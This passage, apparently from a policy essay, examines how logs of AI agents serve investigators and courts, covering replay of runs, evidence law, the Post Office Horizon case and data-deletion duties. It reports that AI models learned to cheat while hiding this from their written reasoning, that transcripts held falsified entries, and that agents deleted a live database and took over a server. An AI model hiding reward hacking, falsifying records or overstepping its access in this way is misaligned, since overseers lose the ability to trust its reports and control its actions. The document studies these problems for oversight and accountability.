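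T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the next token determines whether the agent asks for confirmation (a score of 2) or deletes the database (a score of 1). At a temperature of 1, the agent deletes the database 27% of the time, and at 0.5, 12% of the time. An investigator who has the model and the prompt but not the temperature could therefore be wrong about the risk by a factor of two. The random draw depends on a seed, a starting number that makes the sequence of draws repeatable.

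Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the highest-scoring token, removes the deliberate randomness but not all of the variation. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, (0.4 + 0.4) + 100 gives 101, but 0.4 + (0.4 + 100) gives 100. The order can depend on how many other customers' requests the server is processing. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one request to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that the load on the server no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

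Small differences matter more in long runs, because one changed token alters the input for every later token. If each token had a one in 10,000 chance of differing, a 20,000-token run would match fully only about 14% of the time.

An exact replay needs the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the settings, the seed, the complete context, the state of every tool, the same software, and similar hardware. Tool state is the hardest of these for the hosting company to restore, because the database no longer exists. The company could feed the recorded tool results back to the model, but if the model makes a call that it did not make the first time, there is no recorded result to return. The investigator would then need a working copy of the hosting environment.

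An investigator can start the agent 100 times from the moment before the deletion, count how often it deletes the database, then change one thing and repeat. This is more useful than an exact replay, which is unnecessary for most purposes. If the agent deletes the database in 40 runs with the original prompt and in 5 without the phrase "finish by 03:00", the deadline probably contributed. Even if it never deletes the database in 100 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The experiment requires the weights, settings, context and a copy of the environment, but not the original seed. With a closed model, it also requires the developer's cooperation. Ezell and colleagues note that an investigation may require access to the system, and Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

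### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

If the transcript has the sentence "This database looks live, but deleting it will complete the task," that suggests recklessness. A Google experiment shows why the absence of such a sentence is only weak evidence of an honest mistake.

When Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts, it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) measures the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant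 in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Unmentioned cheating would have roughly quadrupled, while someone searching the transcripts for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

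The change also affects how much an investigator can infer from a clean transcript. Suppose the investigator puts the probability of cheating at 50% before reading it, and that honest runs never mention cheating. If cheating runs stay silent as often as they did at the start of Google's run, a clean transcript lowers that probability to about 10%. If they stay silent as often as they did at the end, it falls only to about 27%. These figures come from one small run, and other models will have different ones, but an investigator still needs to know whether the developer trained the model on its written reasoning, so the developer should record this for every version.

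That record would not settle the question alone. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training runs on open models that included a common penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. The model learned to cheat while its reasoning described solving the problem honestly. Cheng also notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored very high on a test, created after the model's release, of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. This is another reason to keep old weights, because a later test can change how investigators interpret an old transcript.

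Some of a model's reasoning may never appear as text. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's Astra model was to use a technique that lets it work partly outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. A transcript can explain less of what a model did when more of the work happens this way.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping. In Google's run, the model mentioned most of its shortcuts even at the end, and an investigator can use such admissions to decide where to look. When Anthropic judges a model's motives, it treats the reasoning cautiously and also considers what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. For the deleted database, an investigator could check whether the agent had a tool for measuring recent traffic, whether it used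 it, and what it did with the result.

### What it would cost to store

A rough estimate shows which records are expensive to store. Suppose a large deployer runs a million agent sessions a day, each with 50 model calls. The model's input grows steadily from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens over each session. A token takes about four bytes, and each call adds two kilobytes of times, identifiers and settings. Storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, roughly the price of ordinary cloud storage.

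If the company stores each message once, a session contains 400 kilobytes of text and 100 kilobytes of other data. Compression might reduce the total to a quarter, or 125 kilobytes. If the company instead saves the full input of every call, it stores the early messages up to 50 times, and a session takes up about 11 megabytes before compression. An agent that works by looking at a screen might also produce 50 screenshots of 500 kilobytes each.

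| What the company keeps | Per session | One year of sessions | Cost of storing them for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message once, compressed | 125 kB | 46 TB | $11,000 |
| Full input of every call, uncompressed | 11 MB | 4,000 TB | $960,000 |
| Each message once, compressed, plus screenshots | 25 MB | 9,200 TB | $2.2 million |

If the sessions cost ten cents each to run, the company spends $36.5 million a year on them, and the cheapest option adds about 0.03% to that. Extra copies for safety would multiply the storage cost by two or three. Keeping the weights is also cheap for the developer. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which costs $480 a year to store for each version.

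The cost of storage is a poor reason not to keep text records, since storing a transcript of two million tokens for a year would cost about a fifth of a cent. Reading one costs far more, around $300 per transcript in Wijk and colleagues' analysis. Protecting the records is also expensive, because transcripts can contain passwords and customers' private data, and a central store of them is an obvious target for thieves.

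The company should save screenshots and copies of outside systems more selectively. If the customer's database held 500 gigabytes, one copy would take as much space as a day of the company's uncompressed transcripts, so copying it before every action would be impractical. Copying it only before a deletion and keeping the copy for 30 days would cost about $10, and the company could also use the copy to restore the customer's orders.

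## When does a court accept a machine's log as evidence?

A log can help an injured customer in court only if the judge admits it. US federal judges apply the Federal Rules of Evidence, which contain no special rule for computer logs, so lawyers have to rely on rules written mainly for paper documents and human witnesses.

Suppose the customer who lost the order database sues both the hosting company and the developer of the model. The developer offers a transcript of the agent's run to show that the hosting company had put the live database on the deletion list. The developer's lawyer has to show that the transcript is genuine and answer any hearsay objection. If the jury could not evaluate the transcript without help, the lawyer also needs an expert.

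### Showing that a log is genuine

Rule 901 covers authentication, which means showing that an item is what the party offering it claims. The standard is low, since the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine. An engineer could testify that she exported the transcript from the developer's servers and recognises it. A distinctive detail, such as a session identifier that matches the hosting company's records, could also be enough.

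Rule 901(b)(9) also lets a party authenticate an item by describing the process or system that produced it and showing that the process or system gives accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, examines 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discuss this provision. The courts found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in twelve. The party offering the evidence had relied on the provision in only two. Thirteen opinions also mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge, which is usually easier to supply because the witness does not have to prove that the machine was accurate.

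In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a witness had used an Apple AirTag to track missing mail. She did not know how the device worked internally, but the appeals court accepted her testimony about using it.

Other judges have demanded much more. In *In re Vinhnee* (2005), American Express failed to get its electronic account records admitted against a bankrupt customer, even though the customer did not come to the trial. The company's witness could not explain how its computers kept the records accurate. The appeals panel wanted to know who could access the database, how the company logged changes to it, and what backups and audits it had. Most courts are less strict, but these are good questions to ask an AI developer.

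### Certificates and matching hashes

A company does not always have to send a witness. Under Rule 902, a qualified person can sign a certificate instead, provided that the other side gets notice and a fair chance to inspect the record. Three kinds of certificate matter for logs:

- Rule 902(11) covers business records. The signer certifies that the company made the record at or near the time of the event, as a regular practice.
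- Rule 902(13) covers the output of an electronic system. The signer certifies that the system produces accurate results.
- Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data. The signer certifies that a process of digital identification, normally a comparison of hashes, shows the copy to be exact.

A common type of hash has 256 bits and so about 10⁷⁷ possible values, which means two different files will practically never have the same hash by accident. If the hashes of the original and the copy match, the court can treat the files as identical.

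A certificate may not be enough to authenticate machine data if it does not address the accuracy of the system that produced the data. In *Magee v. Noe* (2023), a Mississippi court held for this reason that data on a UPS truck's movements was not self-authenticating. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), prosecutors in New York offered spreadsheets of encrypted messages that someone had allegedly decrypted and organised with AI. The judge declined to admit the spreadsheets as a category because the government's certificate did nothing to establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable.

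The official who drafts the federal evidence rules thinks the *Gogic* court arguably confused authenticity with accuracy, because a genuine record can still be wrong. The wording of Rule 901(b)(9) makes the two easy to confuse. Even so, authentication may be the only stage at which a judge asks about accuracy, since the rules contain no general reliability test for ordinary computer records.

### What each handover requires

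The developer's transcript may pass from a server to an engineer, then to the company's lawyers, an outside law firm and the customer's expert. At each handover, somebody should document who gave the file to whom and when, how they transferred it, who could access it afterwards, and its hash before and after. If the law firm converts the file into a readable document, the hash will change. The firm needs to keep the original and describe the conversion so that the expert can repeat it.

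Gaps in this history usually affect how much weight the jury gives the evidence, not whether the jury sees it. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court described this as the normal position. It follows from the low standard in Rule 901, since a file can be genuine even if the record of where it was kept is incomplete. A gap can also be harmless if the hashes match. If the engineer's hash from Monday matches the expert's from Friday, nobody altered the file in between.

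The possibility of tampering is rarely enough to exclude a record. In *United States v. Bonallo* (1988), a bank employee convicted of fraud involving cash machines argued that someone could have altered the computer records. The appeals court held that this possibility alone did not make them untrustworthy. The rule is sensible when both sides can examine the computer, but it is less fair to a customer whose opponent controls the log, because any evidence of tampering is probably on the opponent's machines.

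### Is a log hearsay?

Hearsay is a person's out-of-court statement that a party offers as evidence that its content is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine that person, but there are many exceptions.

The federal definition of hearsay covers only statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of entering the United States illegally said that border agents had arrested him in Mexico. The government offered a satellite image on which Google Earth had placed a marker at the coordinates the agents recorded. The appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay, because a program had placed it automatically. By the same reasoning, an automatic log entry showing that an AI agent called a deletion tool at 02:10 is not hearsay.

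A transcript also contains human statements. An instruction such as "delete the unused databases" is not an assertion, so it is normally not hearsay when a party offers it to show what someone told the agent. An engineer's note that "the customer approved this deletion" is hearsay if the hosting company offers it to prove that the customer approved.

Such a note might qualify under the business-records exception in Rule 803(6). Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information, at or near the time, and the company must have kept it as a regular practice in the course of its business. The opponent can block it by showing that the source or the method was untrustworthy. A report that a developer writes after an incident is harder to fit under the exception. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a train driver's statement about an accident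 as a business record, because the railway had taken it mainly for use in litigation.

These problems largely disappear when the customer uses the developer's documents against the developer, because the rules do not count a party's own statements as hearsay when its opponent offers them.

The agent's written reasoning is the oddest case, since it reads like testimony but no person wrote it. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, considers the hearsay rule a poor fit for AI output because nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin would still extend the rule to cover it. In an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), he points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Under his proposal, courts would use the existing hearsay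 exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit. They would then have to decide whether a customer could use an agent's reasoning against its developer as if the developer had written it.

### When a log needs an expert

Under Rule 702, the party offering expert testimony must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. An expert who uses an AI tool has to justify relying on it. If someone without expertise simply reads out the tool's answer, Rule 702 does not clearly apply.

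In August 2025, the federal rules committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. It would have applied the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, many of them critical of that phrase. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that the phrase, taken literally, would cover any computer printout.

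In May 2026, the committee narrowed the draft to products of artificial intelligence. The party offering the evidence would have to give notice and normally need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

Even this version would not cover most of what an AI log contains, because a record that an agent deleted a database at 02:10, for example, is not an expert opinion. The draft probably would cover an AI model's analysis of the transcripts, like the reports that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for the Hugging Face investigation. According to a note attached to the draft, judges should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system. Having these questions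 in an official text would help an injured customer.

The draft federal rule on machine-generated evidence could not take effect before December 2029. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that a higher committee sent the draft back for further study in June 2026. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes plans for an October 2026 symposium on whether courts need the rule. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the wider project.

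People disagree about whether parties are already offering AI evidence without an expert. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), a witness reported finding no case in which a party had offered generative AI's conclusions this way. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already doing so with AI evidence, especially in criminal cases. Both claims could be true, because a search of published opinions misses most trials, and tools such as facial recognition are not generative AI.

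The committee is also keeping a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for deepfakes. A party who alleged that generative AI had fabricated an item would have to present some evidence of the fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The rule could help a party challenge a transcript that a chatbot had invented, but not one that an employee had edited by hand.

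### The Post Office and Horizon

Britain's Post Office used computer records to prosecute people who had little means of checking them. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of its branches. From 1999, the Post Office equipped those branches with Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built and ran. When a branch had less cash than Horizon showed it should, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster. It prosecuted 736 subpostmasters over 15 years, according to GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*.

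Many of the shortfalls existed only in the software. At the Dalmellington branch in Scotland in 2015, a user tried to record an £8,000 cash transfer. The screen did not clear, the user pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The accounts then showed £24,000 more than the branch had. An exact copy of those accounts, with a matching hash, would have contained the same error.

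The law made such errors hard to challenge. Until 1999, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement just as Horizon was arriving in branches, and courts went back to presuming that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Expert Witness Institute explains that if the defendant produces such evidence, the party relying on the record must prove that the computer was working properly.

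Subpostmasters seldom had the evidence they needed to challenge Horizon's records. They could print only limited reports in their branches, while Fujitsu held the detailed transaction logs. The Post Office could request extracts, but its contract covered only a certain number each year, and in many prosecutions it never obtained them. The defendants also lacked Fujitsu's records of known errors in Horizon.

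In 2010, a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. Her lawyers had asked for more of Horizon's data. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. In 2013, a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that the engineer had known about bugs in Horizon and had not disclosed them when he testified in such cases.

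Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely, though the Post Office denied for years that anyone could. They could insert transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and in the early version of Horizon they could make the subpostmaster appear responsible for them. The log could therefore be wrong about who had acted as well as how much money was missing.

The facts came out when 555 subpostmasters jointly brought a civil case, *Bates v Post Office*. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts many times, and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". Fujitsu's error records were crucial because the experts could use them to trace known faults to particular branches.

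In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, in *Hamilton v Post Office*. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew, and that the defendants could not have had fair trials. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024, but the statute did not cover the about 100 cases that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had brought against subpostmasters. The DWP's review of those cases was still unfinished in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

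### Has Britain changed the presumption?

The presumption still stands. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on it between January and April 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), but had not published an outcome by September 2026.

In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption that computer evidence is reliable through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. The amendment, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew it after talks with the minister, who seemed to prefer changing the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, asked whether the government would also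 change the rules for civil cases.

Successive governments have resisted reform because almost every criminal case involves some computer evidence, and proving that each machine worked could delay trials. But the amendment would have required proof only where someone raised a reasonable challenge. Lord Arbuthnot also cited a letter from the minister about stricter rules abroad, such as France's requirement that a party show digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. He observed that criminal courts in these countries were still functioning.

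The ministry would limit any reform to evidence that software generates, leaving out evidence that a device merely captures or records. An AI transcript contains both, since the model generates the reasoning and a recorder captures the tool calls. The reform could also fail to cover faults like the one at Dalmellington, where the software went wrong while recording a transaction.

Abolishing the presumption would not be enough. National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* reports that the government accepts abolition would not stop a party from misleading a court about its computer evidence. The old requirement was also easy to meet. In *R v Shephard* (1993), Britain's highest court accepted a store detective's word that the shop's tills had been working. The subpostmasters needed the error records and the truth about remote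 access at least as much as a different burden of proof.

American law has no general presumption of this kind, but the business-records exception can have a similar effect. Once a company has certified its record, the opponent has to show that the record is untrustworthy, and may need the company's own files to do so. US civil procedure gives the opponent broad rights to demand those files, if the company still has them.

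### A transcript certified by its developer

In the lawsuit over the deleted database, the developer exports the agent's transcript, and an engineer signs all three certificates. The judge will probably admit the transcript.

| Certificate | What it supports | What the customer can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 902(14), exact copy | The exhibit matches the file on the developer's server at the time of export | Whether anyone changed the file before the developer computed the first hash |
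| 902(13), accurate system | The logging software normally records the model's inputs and outputs correctly | Whether it did so that night, and whether what the agent wrote was true |
| 902(11), business record | The developer made the record at the time, as a regular practice | Whether the developer left out other relevant records |

The gap in the first row can be long. If the developer first hashes the file when its lawyers ask for it, six months after the deletion, matching hashes show only that the file hasn't changed since it was hashed. Developers can close this gap by sending hashes to an outsider as they create the log.

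On the second row, the engineer could honestly certify that the software captured every word the agent produced, even if some of those words were false, like the falsified entries in the Hugging Face transcripts. A party would probably need an expert to persuade the jury that the agent's stated reason for the deletion was the real one. A New York court similarly suggested in *Loma Deli Grocery Corp. v. United States* (2021) that an algorithm's output would require an expert report but the underlying transaction data would not.

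Omitted records are the most serious problem for the customer. OpenAI could truthfully have certified each transcript in its first set for the Hugging Face investigators, even though the set was incomplete. Rule 106 lets a party insist that the court also consider other parts of a record, or related records, when fairness requires it, but the customer has to know that they exist. If a memory the agent saved in an August session explains the deletion, a complete transcript of the November run may contain no sign that the August session matters.

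The customer should therefore ask how the developer searched for the transcript, what else the search found, and who could edit or delete the log. The *Bates* case suggests also asking for the developer's list of known faults in its logging software.

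## What happens when a developer loses or deletes logs?

The injured customer can demand the developer's files only while they exist. Lawyers call it spoliation when a party loses, destroys or alters evidence it had a duty to preserve. Most of the data deletion that companies do is lawful, so a US court first works out when the duty began and what it covered.

### When the duty begins

In November 1994, Mark Silvestri crashed his landlady's Chevrolet into a utility pole, and the airbag did not inflate. His lawyer hired two experts to examine the car. One of them told the lawyer that Silvestri had a case against General Motors and that the company needed to see the car. Nobody told General Motors until Silvestri sued almost three years later, long after a repair shop had fixed and sold the car.

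In *Silvestri v. General Motors Corp* (2001), General Motors wanted to show that the angle and speed of the impact should not have triggered the airbag. Its expert needed measurements from many points on the car's crumpled front, but Silvestri's experts could offer only one, from memory. The airbag's electronic module showed no fault, and one of Silvestri's experts then questioned whether it was the original. In an opinion by Judge Niemeyer, the appeals court upheld the dismissal of the whole case. A dissenting judge thought dismissal was excessive, since General Motors' own expert had said he had enough information to form an opinion.

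Under this decision, the duty to preserve evidence begins before any lawsuit, once a party reasonably should know that the evidence may matter in litigation it anticipates. A party that does not control the evidence must still tell the other side where it is or that someone may destroy it.

The duty to preserve evidence applies to injured people as well as companies. If the customer wipes the damaged server to restore the order database, without first copying the server or warning anyone, the court may penalise the customer. If the hosting company expects a lawsuit and knows that the developer deletes its logs after 30 days, it may have to tell the customer while there is still time to ask for them.

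### What a company has to keep

Laura Zubulake, a trader at the bank UBS, filed a discrimination complaint in August 2001 and sued the following February. Judge Scheindlin (2003), in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, held that the bank's duty to preserve evidence had begun in April 2001. By then her supervisor was already thinking she might sue, and colleagues were labelling emails about her as privileged although no lawyer had received them. Almost everyone who dealt with Zubulake expected her to sue, whereas the worries of one or two employees would not normally create a duty for a whole firm.

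A company in this position must keep a copy of the relevant material from the "key players", the employees likely to have useful information, and suspend any routine deletion that would destroy it. Lawyers call this a litigation hold. The company does not have to keep every document. Scheindlin thought requiring that would cripple large corporations, which are almost always in litigation.

A legal hold for an AI agent needs to cover different records, because the key player at 02:10 was a program. These include the transcript, the full system prompt, the model version and whatever the agent saved to memory in August. A lawyer who put only the engineers' email on hold would miss nearly all of these records.

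In 2003, Judge Scheindlin refused to let the jury assume that UBS's missing backup tapes would have helped Zubulake. The bank had been careless, perhaps reckless, but nothing suggested that the lost emails were worse for it than the surviving ones. But she made UBS pay for Zubulake's lawyers to question several witnesses again.

Those interviews showed that employees had deleted relevant emails after lawyers told them to keep everything. Zubulake identified at least 45 deleted emails that had turned up elsewhere. Messages about plans to dismiss her survived only because a colleague had kept copies. In July 2004, Scheindlin found that the deletion was wilful, ordered UBS to pay more of Zubulake's costs, and allowed the jury to infer that the lost emails would have hurt the bank's case.

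Zubulake could prove what UBS had deleted because everyone who receives an email has a copy. An agent's transcript may exist in only one place. If that copy is lost or deleted, the injured customer could know that a record is gone but be unable to show what was in it, as Zubulake was before the second round of interviews.

### Rule 37(e), step by step

Since December 2015, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has governed the loss of electronic data in federal lawsuits. e-Discovery Team reproduces the rule with the drafting committee's explanation. A court works through these questions in order:

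| Question | What follows | In the database case |
|---|---|---|
| Should the party have preserved the data for this litigation? | If not, the rule offers no remedy | Did the developer expect a lawsuit before the transcript expired? |
| Did it lose the data by failing to take reasonable steps? | If it took reasonable steps, no remedy | Did it switch off automatic deletion for that session? |
| Can other evidence restore or replace the data? | If so, the court takes no further measures | Does the hosting company have its own copy? |
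| Did the loss harm the other side's case? | If so, the court may do what is necessary to cure the harm, and no more | Would the transcript have helped explain the deletion? |
| Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the data? | If so, the court may presume that the data was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against that party | Did somebody let the transcript expire to keep it from the customer? |

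The third question, whether the lost data can be replaced from another source, matters for AI logs because several parties often hold part of the record. Lawyers suing Tesla, for example, recovered crash data from a car's own computer after the company said it could not find its copy. But a payment or database company's log can replace only the record of what an agent did, not of what it read.

If the loss of the data harmed the other side's case, the court can choose from many measures short of the severe ones. It could let the customer tell the jury about the missing transcript, or bar the developer's engineer from describing what the transcript contained. It should not use these measures in a way that effectively ends the case, for instance by excluding all the evidence for a party's only defence.

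A court that finds intent can impose the sanctions in the last row of the table without separately finding harm. The committee reasoned that people who destroy evidence to keep it out of court probably expect it to hurt them, while data that a careless company loses might have favoured either side. Before 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed on whether negligence was enough for an adverse inference, an instruction that lets the jury assume missing evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), several had accepted that it could be, and Scheindlin applied that standard in 2003. The new rule rejects the standard for electronic data but does not change the law on physical evidence. A person who carelessly lets a garage repair a wrecked car can therefore still lose a whole case, as Silvestri did, but a company can't lose its case for carelessly deleting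 the car's data.

Judges did not apply the new rule consistently at first. *Amended Rule 37(e)* counted more than 60 decisions that ignored it, often without explanation. When judges do apply it, the most severe measures require what Allman (2024) calls "specific intent", which is hard to prove because the evidence of why a company deleted something is usually inside the company. Sidley (2024) describes a New York case in which the defendant put the relevant employees on its litigation hold three days after their data was gone. The judge imposed sanctions but did not find an intent to deprive, because the defendant had credible explanations for the delay.

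Reasonable steps also need not be perfect. A company that took good precautions is not at fault if a flood, a failed cloud service or a malicious attack destroys its records, although the court may ask whether it knew of the risk. AI agents complicate this excuse. If an agent in the Hugging Face case had wiped the message board after 5 July, OpenAI could have argued that the deletion was an attack outside its control, and a judge could have answered that OpenAI's staff already knew agents had taken over the server.

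### Google's deleted chats

Google's litigation over its app store shows what it takes to prove intent. Google automatically deleted employees' chat messages after 24 hours unless somebody in the chat turned history on, as The Star's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024) explains. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google in August 2020, but Google let employees decide which chats to save until it changed the policy in 2023.

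Judge James Donato found before the trial that Google had wilfully failed to preserve relevant chats. His later order in *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* (Northern District of California, 2024) describes an employee who asked colleagues to turn chat history off so that a discussion about waivers would leave no trail. She also testified that she had "no idea" which messages were relevant to the lawsuit. Other evidence at trial showed that employees had copied lawyers into emails to make them look privileged. Google's chief legal officer had not investigated these practices when Donato questioned him about them.

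Judge Donato considered requiring the jurors to assume that the missing chats were bad for Google, but instead told them that they could assume this if they chose. They found for Epic in December 2023. McKeown's opinion for the appeals court in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025) upheld the verdict. Nobody can tell how much the instruction influenced the jurors, who also heard 45 witnesses and saw more than 300 documents.

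Two other judges considered Google's handling of evidence and imposed no penalty. In the government's case over internet search, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in August 2024 that he was "taken aback" by Google's efforts to avoid a paper trail, but he did not need to rule on them to decide the case. In the advertising technology case, in April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema thought the conduct might well deserve sanctions, but the government had already won on the available evidence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*. IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google, Judge Finds Search Giant Monopolizes Certain* (2025) reports that she did not mean to condone the conduct.

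This approach is reasonable when the injured party wins anyway, but it doesn't help a party who loses because the missing record was the best evidence. Few individual customers could build a case from hundreds of other documents, as Epic and the government did.

### The order to keep ChatGPT's output

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied its articles and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. Other publishers brought similar claims. The Times and the other publishers wanted ChatGPT's past outputs as evidence, but OpenAI was still erasing conversations that users deleted. The publishers feared that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would be especially likely to delete their conversations.

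On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected, mainly citing its users' privacy, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The order did not affect business customers with zero data retention.

The general obligation ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and continue saving logs from certain accounts that the publishers had flagged.

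The parties then disputed which logs OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that seemed relevant, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and in December she refused to reconsider. She considered even conversations without copied text relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

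The publishers were right to resist the search, because it could have missed important records even if done in good faith, as OpenAI's first search did in the Hugging Face case. A random sample lets the other side estimate how often something happens. If ChatGPT copied an article in one conversation in a million, a sample of 20 million conversations would contain about 20 examples. But the sample could include only conversations that OpenAI still had, so it under-represents users who deleted theirs.

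A sample is also of little use to somebody who needs one particular transcript. OpenAI held tens of billions of conversations, so any given one had at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in the sample.

The broad preservation order is no longer in force, but the January ruling on the sample puts publishers in a stronger position than most people who want AI logs. The cases were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

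### Duties that follow from the 2026 incidents

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence probably began about four months earlier, on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files. Any lawyer who heard about that would have expected claims.

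Because the complaint is about safeguards, the duty to preserve evidence should cover much more than the transcripts. It should include the monitoring alert of 27 June, the on-call team's reasons for letting the test continue, and the staff's messages about the agents' message boards. It should also include the files of the research model that OpenAI has deactivated, since an expert might want to run it. METR and Redwood's researchers had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the lawsuit could uncover evidence that their investigation could not.

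In California state court, the state's own rules apply instead of Rule 37(e). They also protect a company that loses data through the routine, good-faith operation of its systems. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a California appeals court held that this protection ends once litigation is reasonably foreseeable, meaning probable or likely to arise from an event. The discovery of stolen credentials would probably meet that test, but an employee's vague worry would not.

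The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has also demanded records from Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly including documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). A company that receives such a demand must stop deleting the material it covers. In January 2024 the agency updated its standard wording to make clear that this includes workplace chats and self-deleting messages. Anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation also risks up to 20 years in prison, which is a much stronger deterrent than an unfavourable jury instruction.

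The wording of the demands determines which transcripts they cover. A hold limited to "safety incidents" might let the developer decide which sessions count as incidents, and it might not cover the ordinary sessions an investigator would need for comparison.

The committee that drafted Rule 37(e) warned that a duty to keep records for one purpose does not automatically create a duty to keep them for an unrelated lawsuit. If Anthropic or OpenAI deleted a transcript that it should have kept for the government, the customer with the lost database would still have to show that the company should have kept it for the customer's case. But if the transcript survived because the government demanded it, the customer can ask for it like any other document.

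### The European alternative

A company's reason for failing to produce its records matters less under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). The directive covers software, and therefore AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the older directive continues to govern earlier products.

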